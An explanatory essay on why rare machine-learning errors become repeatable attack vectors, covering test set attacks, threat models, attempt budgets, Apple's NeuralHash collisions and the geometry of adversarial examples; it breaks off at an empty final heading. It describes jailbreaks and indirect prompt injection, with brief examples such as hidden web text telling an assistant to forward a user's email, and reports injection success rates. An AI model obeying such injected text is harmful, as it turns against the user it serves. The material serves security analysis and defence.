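# Rare machine-learning errors as attack vectors, and error limits for systems under attack

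## Error rates in ordinary use and under attack

Machine-learning systems learn from examples how to sort, score or generate things, and all of them make mistakes. The usual measure is the error rate, the share of inputs for which the system's output is wrong. Developers estimate it by testing the system on a sample of inputs whose correct answers they know. The rate can be very low for a spam filter, a phone that unlocks by face or a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, and developers often rely heavily on a low rate to justify releasing the system.

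*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts the known ways such systems go wrong into unintentional failures and intentional ones, where an adversary is working to subvert the system. Of the eleven kinds of attack it lists, seven involve no traditional break-in. The attacker sends inputs through the same interface as other users. An error that one user meets by accident can therefore be caused deliberately by another, and someone who has learned how to cause it may be able to do so at will, even if ordinary users almost never encounter it.

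### A rate over which inputs?

An error rate describes a system together with a distribution of inputs, that is, which inputs turn up and how often. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this exact for programs that classify images. They write E for the error set, meaning all the inputs on which a given model errs. (For an image filter, E contains every possible picture the filter would misjudge, including pictures nobody has taken yet.) If p is the distribution of natural images, then

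error rate = Pr[x ∈ E], with x drawn from p.

Replacing p with another distribution q, such as the same images with random speckle added, changes the error rate but not the model or its error set. The *ordinary error rate* is the error rate over inputs from normal, non-hostile use.

An attacker's inputs come from a different distribution than the inputs a system receives in ordinary use. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines a learning algorithm's performance as its expected loss over the distribution that supplies the data, and models the adversary as presenting a modified distribution, whatever the kind of attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that any method an attacker uses to make inputs defines some distribution over them. Errors measured on ordinary traffic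 are therefore informative about the attacker's inputs only to the extent that those inputs resemble ordinary traffic.

A model that rarely makes an error in ordinary use can make it every time under attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models (the programs behind chatbots), includes a paper-reviewing task. On this task, a model produced the result an attacker would want 3% of the time with no attack and 100% of the time with the simplest attack in the set.

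### An image filter with one error in 10,000

A hypothetical photo-sharing site uses a filter to block prohibited images, and it misclassifies 1 upload in 10,000. With a million uploads a day, the filter makes about 100 errors daily, scattered among the site's users, and nobody can tell beforehand which photos it will misclassify.

If someone finds a prohibited image that the filter lets through, they can upload it repeatedly and succeed each time, because the filter always gives the same answer to the same file.

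| Who uploads | Uploads in a day | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| One person resubmitting one image | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Everyone together | 1,000,010 | 110 | 0.011% |

If a system averages 100 errors a day, staff who watch only the overall rate will probably miss ten extra errors, because the daily count varies by about 10 through chance alone.

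The figure of 1 in 10,000 also understates the risk because it covers all uploads, nearly all of which are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of the million uploads are prohibited images, and that the filter misses 50 of them and wrongly blocks 50 innocent photos. Someone who uploads only prohibited images then gets through 5% of the time, which is 500 times the overall error rate, without needing any skill or searching for images the filter misses.

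Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for an attack in which the adversary alters nothing and either hopes that the system will get an ordinary input wrong or keeps submitting ordinary inputs until it does. Every system with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable unless something limits the number of attempts. They give the example of a phone app that judges whether a photo shows a hot dog. Twitter users, apparently without any expertise in machine learning, fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

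The filter example assumes that the site leaves the filter unchanged, fails to recognise the repeated file, and keeps letting this person upload. Whether an attacker can exploit a real error depends on conditions like these.

Apple faced this problem in practice in August 2021, after it proposed to compare photos on their way to its iCloud storage with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The comparison used NeuralHash, a program that gives copies of the same picture the same short code. In its security review, Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches in 100 million photographs. It then assumed a rate about 33 times higher, 1 in a million, and required 30 matches before its servers could open any of an account's matching images. It calculated that this kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

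In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), Brad Dwyer checked Apple's figure for accidental matches by searching 1.43 million public images, by his count more than 2 trillion pairs. He found two pairs of plainly different pictures with the same code, one of them a nail and a ski, and judged Apple's figure to be roughly right. But by then a developer had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and posted it online, and 9to5Mac reported that within hours researchers had deliberately made two different images with matching codes.

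The trillion-to-one figure is based on false matches occurring by chance. Someone who knows a code in the database and can make a false match deliberately can presumably make thirty and send them all to the same victim. Apple responded that a second, independent network on its servers checked every match before human reviewers looked at it. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) complained that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". That seems harsh, given the threshold, the second check and the reviewers. Dwyer thought it unclear how hard it would be to make one image that passed both automatic checks. Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security, according to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, whose own experiments found further collisions between different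 pictures of human faces. The accidental error rate held up fairly well, but it did not indicate how quickly someone could produce a false match deliberately.

### Describing an attacker

Any definite claim about deliberate failures has to specify who is attempting them. A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. A threat model for the image filter might describe an attacker who wants a particular prohibited picture on the site, cannot see the filter's code, can crop or recolour the picture, and has a week and five accounts. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also insist on *adaptive* attacks, which change in response to the system's defences or earlier replies, because an attack tuned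 against older defences may fail against a new one even if the new one is weak.

The *attempt budget* is the number of attempts an attacker can make before running out of money, time or access. If a site closes an account after three blocked uploads, an attacker with five accounts has a budget of 15 blocked attempts. The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, though. *AutoPI* (2026), which compares programs that attack AI agents, notes that 100 attempts by one program can be faster and cheaper than 10 by another, so it compares the programs at equal computing cost.

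The *attack success rate at k attempts* is the share of a set of attack goals that the attacker achieves at least once within a budget of k attempts per goal. If an attacker tries to get 20 pictures past the site's filter, with up to ten attempts for each, and succeeds with 5, the success rate at ten attempts is 25%. The rate depends on the threat model, just as the ordinary error rate depends on the traffic. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or attacker goals, because those rates measure different risks.

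Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get weapon instructions by asking for them as part of a scene in a novel. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, meant to make it act against its user. For example, invisible text on a web page might tell an AI assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection, because it also uses "prompt injection" for text that the attacker types in directly.

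*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A company might pay twenty people to spend a week trying to get its new chatbot to leak customer records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the success rate of attacks on safeguards, the protections developers put in and around their models, had been falling but remained relatively high.

### Average case and worst case

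Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. The average case is easy to estimate because, as Carlini and colleagues note, one can often draw a few hundred or a few thousand inputs from the distribution and average the results. Random sampling doesn't work for the worst case, because the sample will hardly ever contain the single most damaging input an attacker may use. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the results will almost always look the same as those of a system that never fails.

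Testers therefore have to search for bad inputs and report the worst they found. If a search comes back empty, either the errors are not there or the search was too weak, and the result alone does not settle which. Carlini and colleagues give a common formal measure for image classifiers:

mean over ordinary inputs x of [ max over permitted changes x′ of L(f(x′), y) ].

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, L measures how wrong the output is, and x′ ranges over all versions of x within some small distance of it. The formula takes the worst case over changes to each image, then averages over the images. Gilmer and colleagues also note that measures of this kind are expectations over the data, so a good score does not guarantee a good result on any particular image.

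Nearly every learned system, including the image filter, fails on some input, so a worst case with no limits on the attacker is useless as a measure. It is more informative to measure how badly a system does on the worst inputs that an attacker with a stated budget and stated knowledge can find.

### Three questions behind one figure

An error rate or attack success rate may refer to how often a system fails, whether someone can find a failure, or how reliably they can repeat it. No single percentage covers all three. The image filter fails only 1 time in 10,000, but someone can find a failure and then repeat it every time.

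Gilmer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how closely a classifier's ordinary error rate is linked to its security. The body of their paper presents the view that a larger volume of errors should only make a classifier easier to attack, and that anything which raises test error should count as making a system less secure. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in a separate subsection. He considers the volume of errors mostly irrelevant to security and thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, shared between models and highly repeatable. His example is an early attack that computes one specific alteration for each image. The altered images occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability. The two views are partly compatible, since more errors do help an attacker who searches blindly. But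 Goodfellow's example shows that a tiny set of errors can be worse than a larger one if attackers know how to find the errors in the tiny set and cannot locate those in the larger one.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt. They still think testing before release is worthwhile because it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

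Published attack success rates often don't make clear what they measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition that divided successful attacks by all attempts. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 over about 12,000 attempts and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro over about 19,600. The lower rate represents roughly 60 successes, which could be 60 separate lucky attempts or a few good attacks used repeatedly. For some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes began to climb faster partway through, possibly because competitors had found strategies that worked and were reusing them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a figure of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. That figure is not directly comparable with the competition's rates, because it counts success at least once in ten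 attempts rather than the share of all attempts that succeed.

Repeatability is the hardest of the three to judge from published numbers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked on only 5 of 10 attempts, although the method behind it had a reported success rate of 80%. They then counted a prompt as successful only if an automated judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of the usual one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from noise in the grading, and we can learn little from it about whether the attacked models would fail again.

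People usually set limits on error rates with accidents in mind. They multiply the error rate by the number of uses and the harm of each error, then decide whether the total is acceptable. A large site may well accept a hundred misjudged photos a day. But this calculation does not account for an attacker who has found one image the system misjudges and has a reason to keep using it. This suggests the hypothesis that an error limit suited to accidents can be far too lax for attacks. Evidence against it would be that attackers seldom find the errors that ordinary users seldom meet, or that attempt limits and account bans reliably stop attackers before they can exploit a rare error repeatedly.

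## When an error can be exploited

A system that sometimes errs is not necessarily one that somebody can attack. Getting from errors to attacks takes five premises about the attacker:

1. They can influence the input that the system receives.
2. They can find an input on which it errs.
3. They can repeat the error when they want it.
4. They gain something from it.
5. They have no cheaper way to get the same thing.

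All five premises are true of the person who keeps resubmitting one prohibited picture to the photo-sharing site's filter. For many other errors, at least one premise is false, and the ordinary error rate may be a good guide to the risk. Some attackers also need slightly less influence or repetition than the premises require.

### Influencing the input

A model that a company uses only internally may still read material that outsiders wrote. For example, a model that summarises job advertisements for the company's recruiters takes input from anyone who can post one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, treat internal models as less likely targets than, say, a fraud detector that deals with customers. But attacks through outside text do occur. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection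 in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in a public archive of web pages and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections. Website operators had put about 81% of them on their own sites. About 18% were in material that outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts.

An attacker can exploit some errors without influencing the model's input. If a language model tends to refer to the same nonexistent software package, an attacker can publish a harmful package under that name and wait for people to install it.

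### Finding an error with ordinary inputs

The simplest way to find an error is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong, which is called the test set attack. If the system's error rate on such inputs is r, this takes 1/r submissions on average, or 50 at an error rate of 2%.

Not Hotdog, the hot dog app that Gilmer and colleagues describe, was reasonably accurate on natural photos, and the people who fooled it could see only its answers. Some of their pictures were staged jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and only the unstaged ones count as test set attacks. The researchers collected the examples by searching Twitter for the app's hashtag. The examples show that amateurs can find errors, but not how many photos each person had to try, because people presumably don't post the photos that the app gets right.

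Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what happens when the attacker repeats the first error they find. With m submissions in total,

error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m.

The formula applies only when m is larger than 1/r. If a classifier has a 2% error rate and an attacker has 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 to find an error and the remaining 9,950 are all errors, so the error rate under attack is about 99.5%. With enough submissions, that rate approaches 100% for any r above zero. To keep it to 5% against 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow doubts that this is possible for many tasks, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier to get right.

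The calculation assumes that the attacker can fail without consequence. Goodfellow describes a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and a face recognition system checks the photo against a list of people with access. An intruder might wear glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system, but each failure risks arrest, so the intruder has little opportunity to experiment. If the system is on sale, however, the intruder can buy a copy, experiment at home and go to the building only once. A detector of fake images is much more vulnerable, and even 99% accuracy would offer little protection. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload many different fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and spread that one with the detector's apparent approval.

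### Does a higher ordinary error rate make attacks easier?

Gilmer and colleagues used the test set attack to criticise a large body of research on defending image classifiers against attackers who cause errors by changing an image very slightly. They cite eleven papers whose defences increased the number of errors on unaltered images. By their reasoning, such a defence makes a classifier easier to attack for anyone who isn't restricted to slight changes, since that person can submit ordinary images and will find an error sooner.

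Goodfellow dissented, giving more weight to how easily attackers can find errors and reuse them. How far the two positions conflict depends on the attempt budget. Suppose that a defence raises a classifier's ordinary error rate from 2% to 4%:

| Ordinary error rate | Chance of at least one error in 10 ordinary images | Error rate over 10,000 submissions, repeating the first error found |
| --- | --- | --- |
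| 2% | 18% | 99.5% |
| 4% | 34% | 99.75% |

The defence nearly doubles an attacker's chance of success when the attacker gets only ten attempts, as Gilmer and colleagues would predict. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed almost every time with or without it. Goodfellow similarly argued in a later article that lowering the ordinary error rate is no real defence against someone who can find one mistake and keep using it.

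His example of errors with zero total volume sounds paradoxical, because an event with zero probability seems as if it should never happen. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Someone with a pencil can still put a point on the line whenever they like. In the same way, an attacker who can calculate the one harmful alteration for each image doesn't need to come across it by chance. (Digital images are finite in number, so strictly the probability is minute rather than zero, but random testing would miss these errors either way.)

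When different models share errors, an attacker can search for one on their own model and then use it against the real target. This is less reliable than searching on the target itself. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. Even 33% is far above any ordinary error rate that a developer would accept.

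### Errors that do not repeat

Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the memory of the computer running the image filter while it checks a prohibited picture, and the picture gets through. The attacker chose the picture and gained from the error, but the picture did not cause it, so sending it again is no more likely to work than sending any other. The attacker has the same chance of a fault on each upload as everyone else, so the ordinary error rate is the right measure for faults like this. An attacker can improve their chances only by making a huge number of uploads.

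That would change if the flipped bit were part of the stored model, because the filter might then make the same mistake until someone reloaded the model. That would also change if the attacker could cause faults deliberately.

Models whose answers vary between runs are a harder case. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and some defences for image classifiers add random noise to each picture before classifying it. Whether the randomness helps the defender depends on how many errors the attacker needs.

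An attacker who wants a steady supply of errors, such as a spammer, has a somewhat harder task. Goodfellow notes that an input that worked once may fail the next time, so the attacker has to track how often each input works and decide whether to keep looking for a better one. But this protection is limited, because if the model's most probable answer to an input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability below one half, and repeating that input will produce errors more than half the time.

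Randomness can help an attacker who needs only one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, independently each time, the probability that it does so N times in a row is p^N. If an attacker has to use one particular image, and the classifier's answers are fixed and it labels that image correctly, resubmitting the image never helps. If the classifier instead errs at random on 2% of submissions of any image, 100 submissions give the attacker about an 87% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.98^100).

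Lucas and colleagues tested this on a defence that makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared the normal version, which draws fresh noise every time, with one that reuses the same noise. The normal version was less robust against repeated submissions at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defence's designers had used.

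Requiring an error to repeat is therefore too strict for this kind of attacker, who can make up for an error that seldom recurs by trying enough times. Randomness gave some protection in another of their experiments, in which the attack used knowledge of the model to adjust each image. One defence classified 88% of the attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. But cycling through only three fixed patterns recovered the difference.

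Goodfellow would prefer models that keep changing while they are in use. As a toy example, he describes a classifier that remembers every input and declines to judge any it has seen before, so an attacker can't raise the error rate above the ordinary one by repeating a mistake. He doesn't propose it as a practical defence. If two people received the same legitimate email, the classifier would decline to judge the second copy, and an attacker might get around it by slightly altering an input. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also collect thousands of different mistakes beforehand and use each one once.

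### Errors worth nothing, and cheaper routes

An app that sorts a user's own holiday photos might file a beach under "desert". The user could probably reproduce the error every time, but nobody gains from it, so it is only an accident.

People can easily be too confident that an error is not worth exploiting. Amusement seems to be enough of a reward when an attempt takes almost no effort. People fooled the Not Hotdog app just for a joke. When Google scanned the public web for prompt injections, it found many harmless pranks, including hidden instructions for AI assistants to change their tone.

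A useful error is harder to find when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, because most of the system's mistakes will give a different one. Goodfellow roughly adjusts for this by dividing the error rate by the number of possible answers. With ten categories and a 2% error rate, about 0.2% of images would give the answer the attacker wants, so the average search grows from 50 images to 500. In speech recognition the answer is a whole sentence, and there are so many possible sentences that he considers the test set attack ineffective even against a system with no defences.

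Even a valuable, repeatable error may not be worth exploiting if an easier attack works. Researchers have often justified work on slightly altered images with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could just knock the sign over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always prevents the car from recognising the sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so designers already have to make cars that stay safe when no sign is visible. Such a car should also be safer around altered signs.

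Raff and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. Someone who wants to falsify a patient's diagnosis could subtly alter a scan to fool the model that reads it, but changing the patient's record would take much less effort.

Knocking over a road sign is easier than disguising it to fool a car, but it is only a substitute if it achieves the same thing. A fallen sign is obvious and someone will put it back up, whereas a disguised one might go unnoticed for weeks. Knocking over a thousand signs is also about a thousand times as much work as knocking over one, while a sticker design that fools one car might fool every car with the same software. Knocking signs over is clearly the better option for someone who wants to disrupt one junction for an afternoon, but it may not be for someone who wants to cause wider or longer disruption.

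### Do most businesses face such attackers?

Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that resist inputs designed to fool them. They estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. Robust models also tend to make more errors on ordinary inputs. These drawbacks are justified only if attackers account for a large enough share of the inputs, and Raff and colleagues think that for most firms they don't.

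Its evidence is a table of risks and eight case studies. The table rates each type of attack according to how much the attacker knows. It lists attacks that require complete knowledge of a model as impractical, since anyone with that much access probably has easier options. Most of the case studies come from a public list of attacks kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Several are academic demonstrations, or weaknesses that outsiders reported to the company concerned.

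In one real case, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million by sending invoices under other people's identities. Raff and colleagues think that having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recognition model.

The researchers' advice to look for remedies outside the model seems sound, but the evidence that attacks are improbable is weaker. They based the ratings in the table on their own judgement, and they gave a "realistic" rating to attacks in which someone with limited knowledge of a model sends it inputs that cause errors. They also left out cases that relied on human effort alone, which excludes anything like the Not Hotdog pictures. None of the eight cases involves prompt injection.

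The paper also makes large exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to other businesses. In one of its cases, researchers studied an antivirus product that anyone could buy and learned how to make it classify malicious files as harmless. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. Gilmer and colleagues say that spammers and malware writers already have an economic motive to attack. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

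Incident data from 2025 and 2026 partly support the view that attacks on models are uncommon. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the main security risks in applications built on language models. A security executive quoted in the announcement of the 2026 list calls it the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to Cyber Security News, the project gave about 25% of the weight to data on 7,714 incidents and about 75% to practitioners' votes.

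*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first among LLM risks but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, which includes chatbots' ordinary mistakes, was among the most frequent kinds of incident. The project attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams working hard against it, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be true, but the count would also be low if hardly anyone were attacking, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

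Searches of the web give a more direct measure of attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about 1 page in 124,000. With two more sources, they found 15,387 injections in total, of which only 13 were designed to steal data. Thousands were defensive, written to keep AI systems from copying content or to detect automated visitors. They also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Models followed the injections at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when the page's structure was intact.

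These numbers are probably too low, because the search looked for known phrases and did not cover email or private documents. In its own scan, Google found little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects further growth as AI agents become more valuable targets and attacks become cheaper. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these injections.

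Surveys of companies give much higher figures, but they count breaches of AI systems, which need not involve an error by the model. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and IBM (2026) put the figure above 20%. The 2026 study covered 602 organisations that had all experienced breaches, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, so its figure is not the share of all businesses. Of the organisations with breaches of AI systems in 2025, 97% lacked proper controls on who could access those systems, which fits the argument that attackers usually have an easier way in.

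ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which reports on IBM's 2025 findings, describes attacks that manipulate a model's input as rare but potentially very high in impact. Their rarity across all companies offers a bank limited reassurance, because attackers choose their targets by what they can gain.

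## Why a small error rate can place an error close to every input

The test set attack uses unaltered inputs. An attacker can also take an image that the system classifies correctly and alter it until the system gets it wrong. Researchers reported in 2014 that they could make a neural network misclassify a photo with a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*, although some use the term for any input designed to cause an error.

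Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect errors at roughly these distances from almost every photo, given how often these classifiers fail on images with random noise. Finding errors so close had seemed strange because the same networks got most ordinary photos right.

### The distance to the nearest error

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten categories, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and each photo is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two photos is the straight-line distance between their points, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

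Now add random noise to a photo by changing each number by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is linear, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, and the error set is everything behind the wall. The distance d from the original photo to the nearest error is then

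d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 1% of draws fall below −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

Only movement straight towards the wall affects whether a noisy copy is an error. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. A noisy copy is an error if the noise moves it more than d in that direction, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this probability equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

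With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photo is more than 20 times as far away, at σ√n ≈ 5.54. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

The attacker's change can be much smaller than the random noise because the photo has so many dimensions. Each of the 3,072 numbers adds to the length of the noise, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary where errors begin. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can direct the whole change straight toward it. If the attacker's change of 0.23 were spread evenly over the photo, it would alter each number by about 0.004, or roughly one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The random noise alters each number by about 25 steps and is plainly visible as speckle.

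The formula also implies that a lower error rate adds surprisingly little distance:

| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Distance to a typical noisy copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 5.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 5.54 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 | 5.54 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.56 | 5.54 |

Making errors a million times rarer would greatly reduce accidental failures, but it would move the nearest error only 2.4 times further away. An attacker would have to change each pixel value by two or three brightness steps instead of one.

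### A limit that holds for any model

Although neural networks can have curved boundaries, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that they cannot keep their errors far from most noisy images. This theorem is related to an older result that, of all fields with a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area, and the shape with the smallest boundary is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

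In words, if a classifier errs on a given share of noisy images, no arrangement of its errors can put the median noisy image further from an error than a flat boundary would. In symbols, let E be any error set, μ the probability that a noisy copy lands in E, and ε* the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E. Then

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ) if μ < 1/2, and ε* = 0 otherwise.

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. The right-hand side is the same expression as before, but the theorem assumes nothing about the model, so it covers any network, regardless of its training, and any hand-written program. A classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must have an error within 0.23 of at least half of those copies. The theorem's general form also implies an error within about 0.47 of 99% of them.

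However, these guarantees apply only to the noisy copies, not the original photo. In principle, a classifier could have a small error-free zone around every clean photo and still make errors all around that zone.

### How closely image classifiers followed the prediction

Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distances for clean photos too. They tested classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photos. For each photo, they found the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time, then used a search program to look for the nearest error. Most photos were close to the line that the formula predicts.

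In one example, the researchers added noise at σ = 0.08 to a photo of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photo, and they found one by searching at 0.189. Typical noisy copies were 31.4 away. When the researchers searched for any wrong label, they found one at 0.024. The formula seems to give the right scale rather than an exact distance, and the search may miss closer errors.

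For noisy photos, the measured distances to the nearest error were close to the maximum that the theorem allows at the classifiers' error rates. Increasing those distances much further would have required lowering the error rates.

The CIFAR-10 classifier that departed most from the formula had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers search for altered images that fool the model and train it to classify them correctly. Its errors were further from clean photos than its error rate under noise would predict, but this was not true for noisy photos. Most of its gain in distance came from making fewer errors under noise, as the theorem requires.

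A bigger exception was an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary classifier, but with noise at σ = 0.3 it got only 78.2% of digits right, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. It had apparently learned to turn grey pixels into black or white ones, so the comparison with a linear model does not hold for it.

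Reducing errors under noise is itself difficult. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with noise at σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new ones.

### Errors too rare to measure

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which the same reasoning applies to inputs without added noise. The inputs are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

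A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving each point only along the sphere it started on, so the right answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues, in their later critique of research on small changes, describe this study as reliably finding errors at error rates below 1 in 100 million. Twenty million tests without an error cannot establish a rate that low, since at 95% confidence they only rule out rates above about 1 in 7 million. A second, simpler network gives stronger support for the claim. Its boundary is a stretched sphere described by 500 numbers, one for each axis, from which the researchers calculated an estimate of its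 error rate. After training on a million points, more than half of these numbers were wrong, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than 1 in 100 billion. The effects of the wrong numbers almost always cancel out on a random point, but an attacker can choose a point along one bad axis, where the other axes have no effect that could cancel the error.

The researchers also proved that, for any model, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where μ is now the ordinary error rate. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 in 100 million, that is about 0.25. The networks they measured came close to this limit, so in this task errors can be moved much further away only by making far fewer of them. This supports the view that the volume of errors matters for security.

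Errors were avoidable, however. The search found none with fewer than 100 dimensions, and the simpler network learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data.

### Does geometry explain errors on real photos?

The spheres result does not apply directly to real images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from them on average. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. A digit classifier could therefore make about as many errors as this network, but with those errors five times as far from a typical digit. Errors can be further away because handwritten digits vary mostly in a few directions, while points on a sphere vary equally in all of them.

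Later measurements on image collections supported this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) suggested that high-dimensional geometry was not the only reason existing classifiers were weak. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used tighter estimates and concluded that it was not the main reason. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a small part of the space, and gives evidence that natural images are.

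Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, also found that real image classes occupy tiny volumes, so the theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable have no useful implications for them. But errors became easier to reach as images got larger. The researchers made copies of the same photos at several sizes, trained 16 classifiers for each size, and attacked the most robust. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels reduced the average squared change per pixel that an attacker needed by a factor of about 6 in one collection and more than 20 in another. The total straight-line distance went up somewhat, since the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the way neural networks work.

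### Image models in 2025 and 2026

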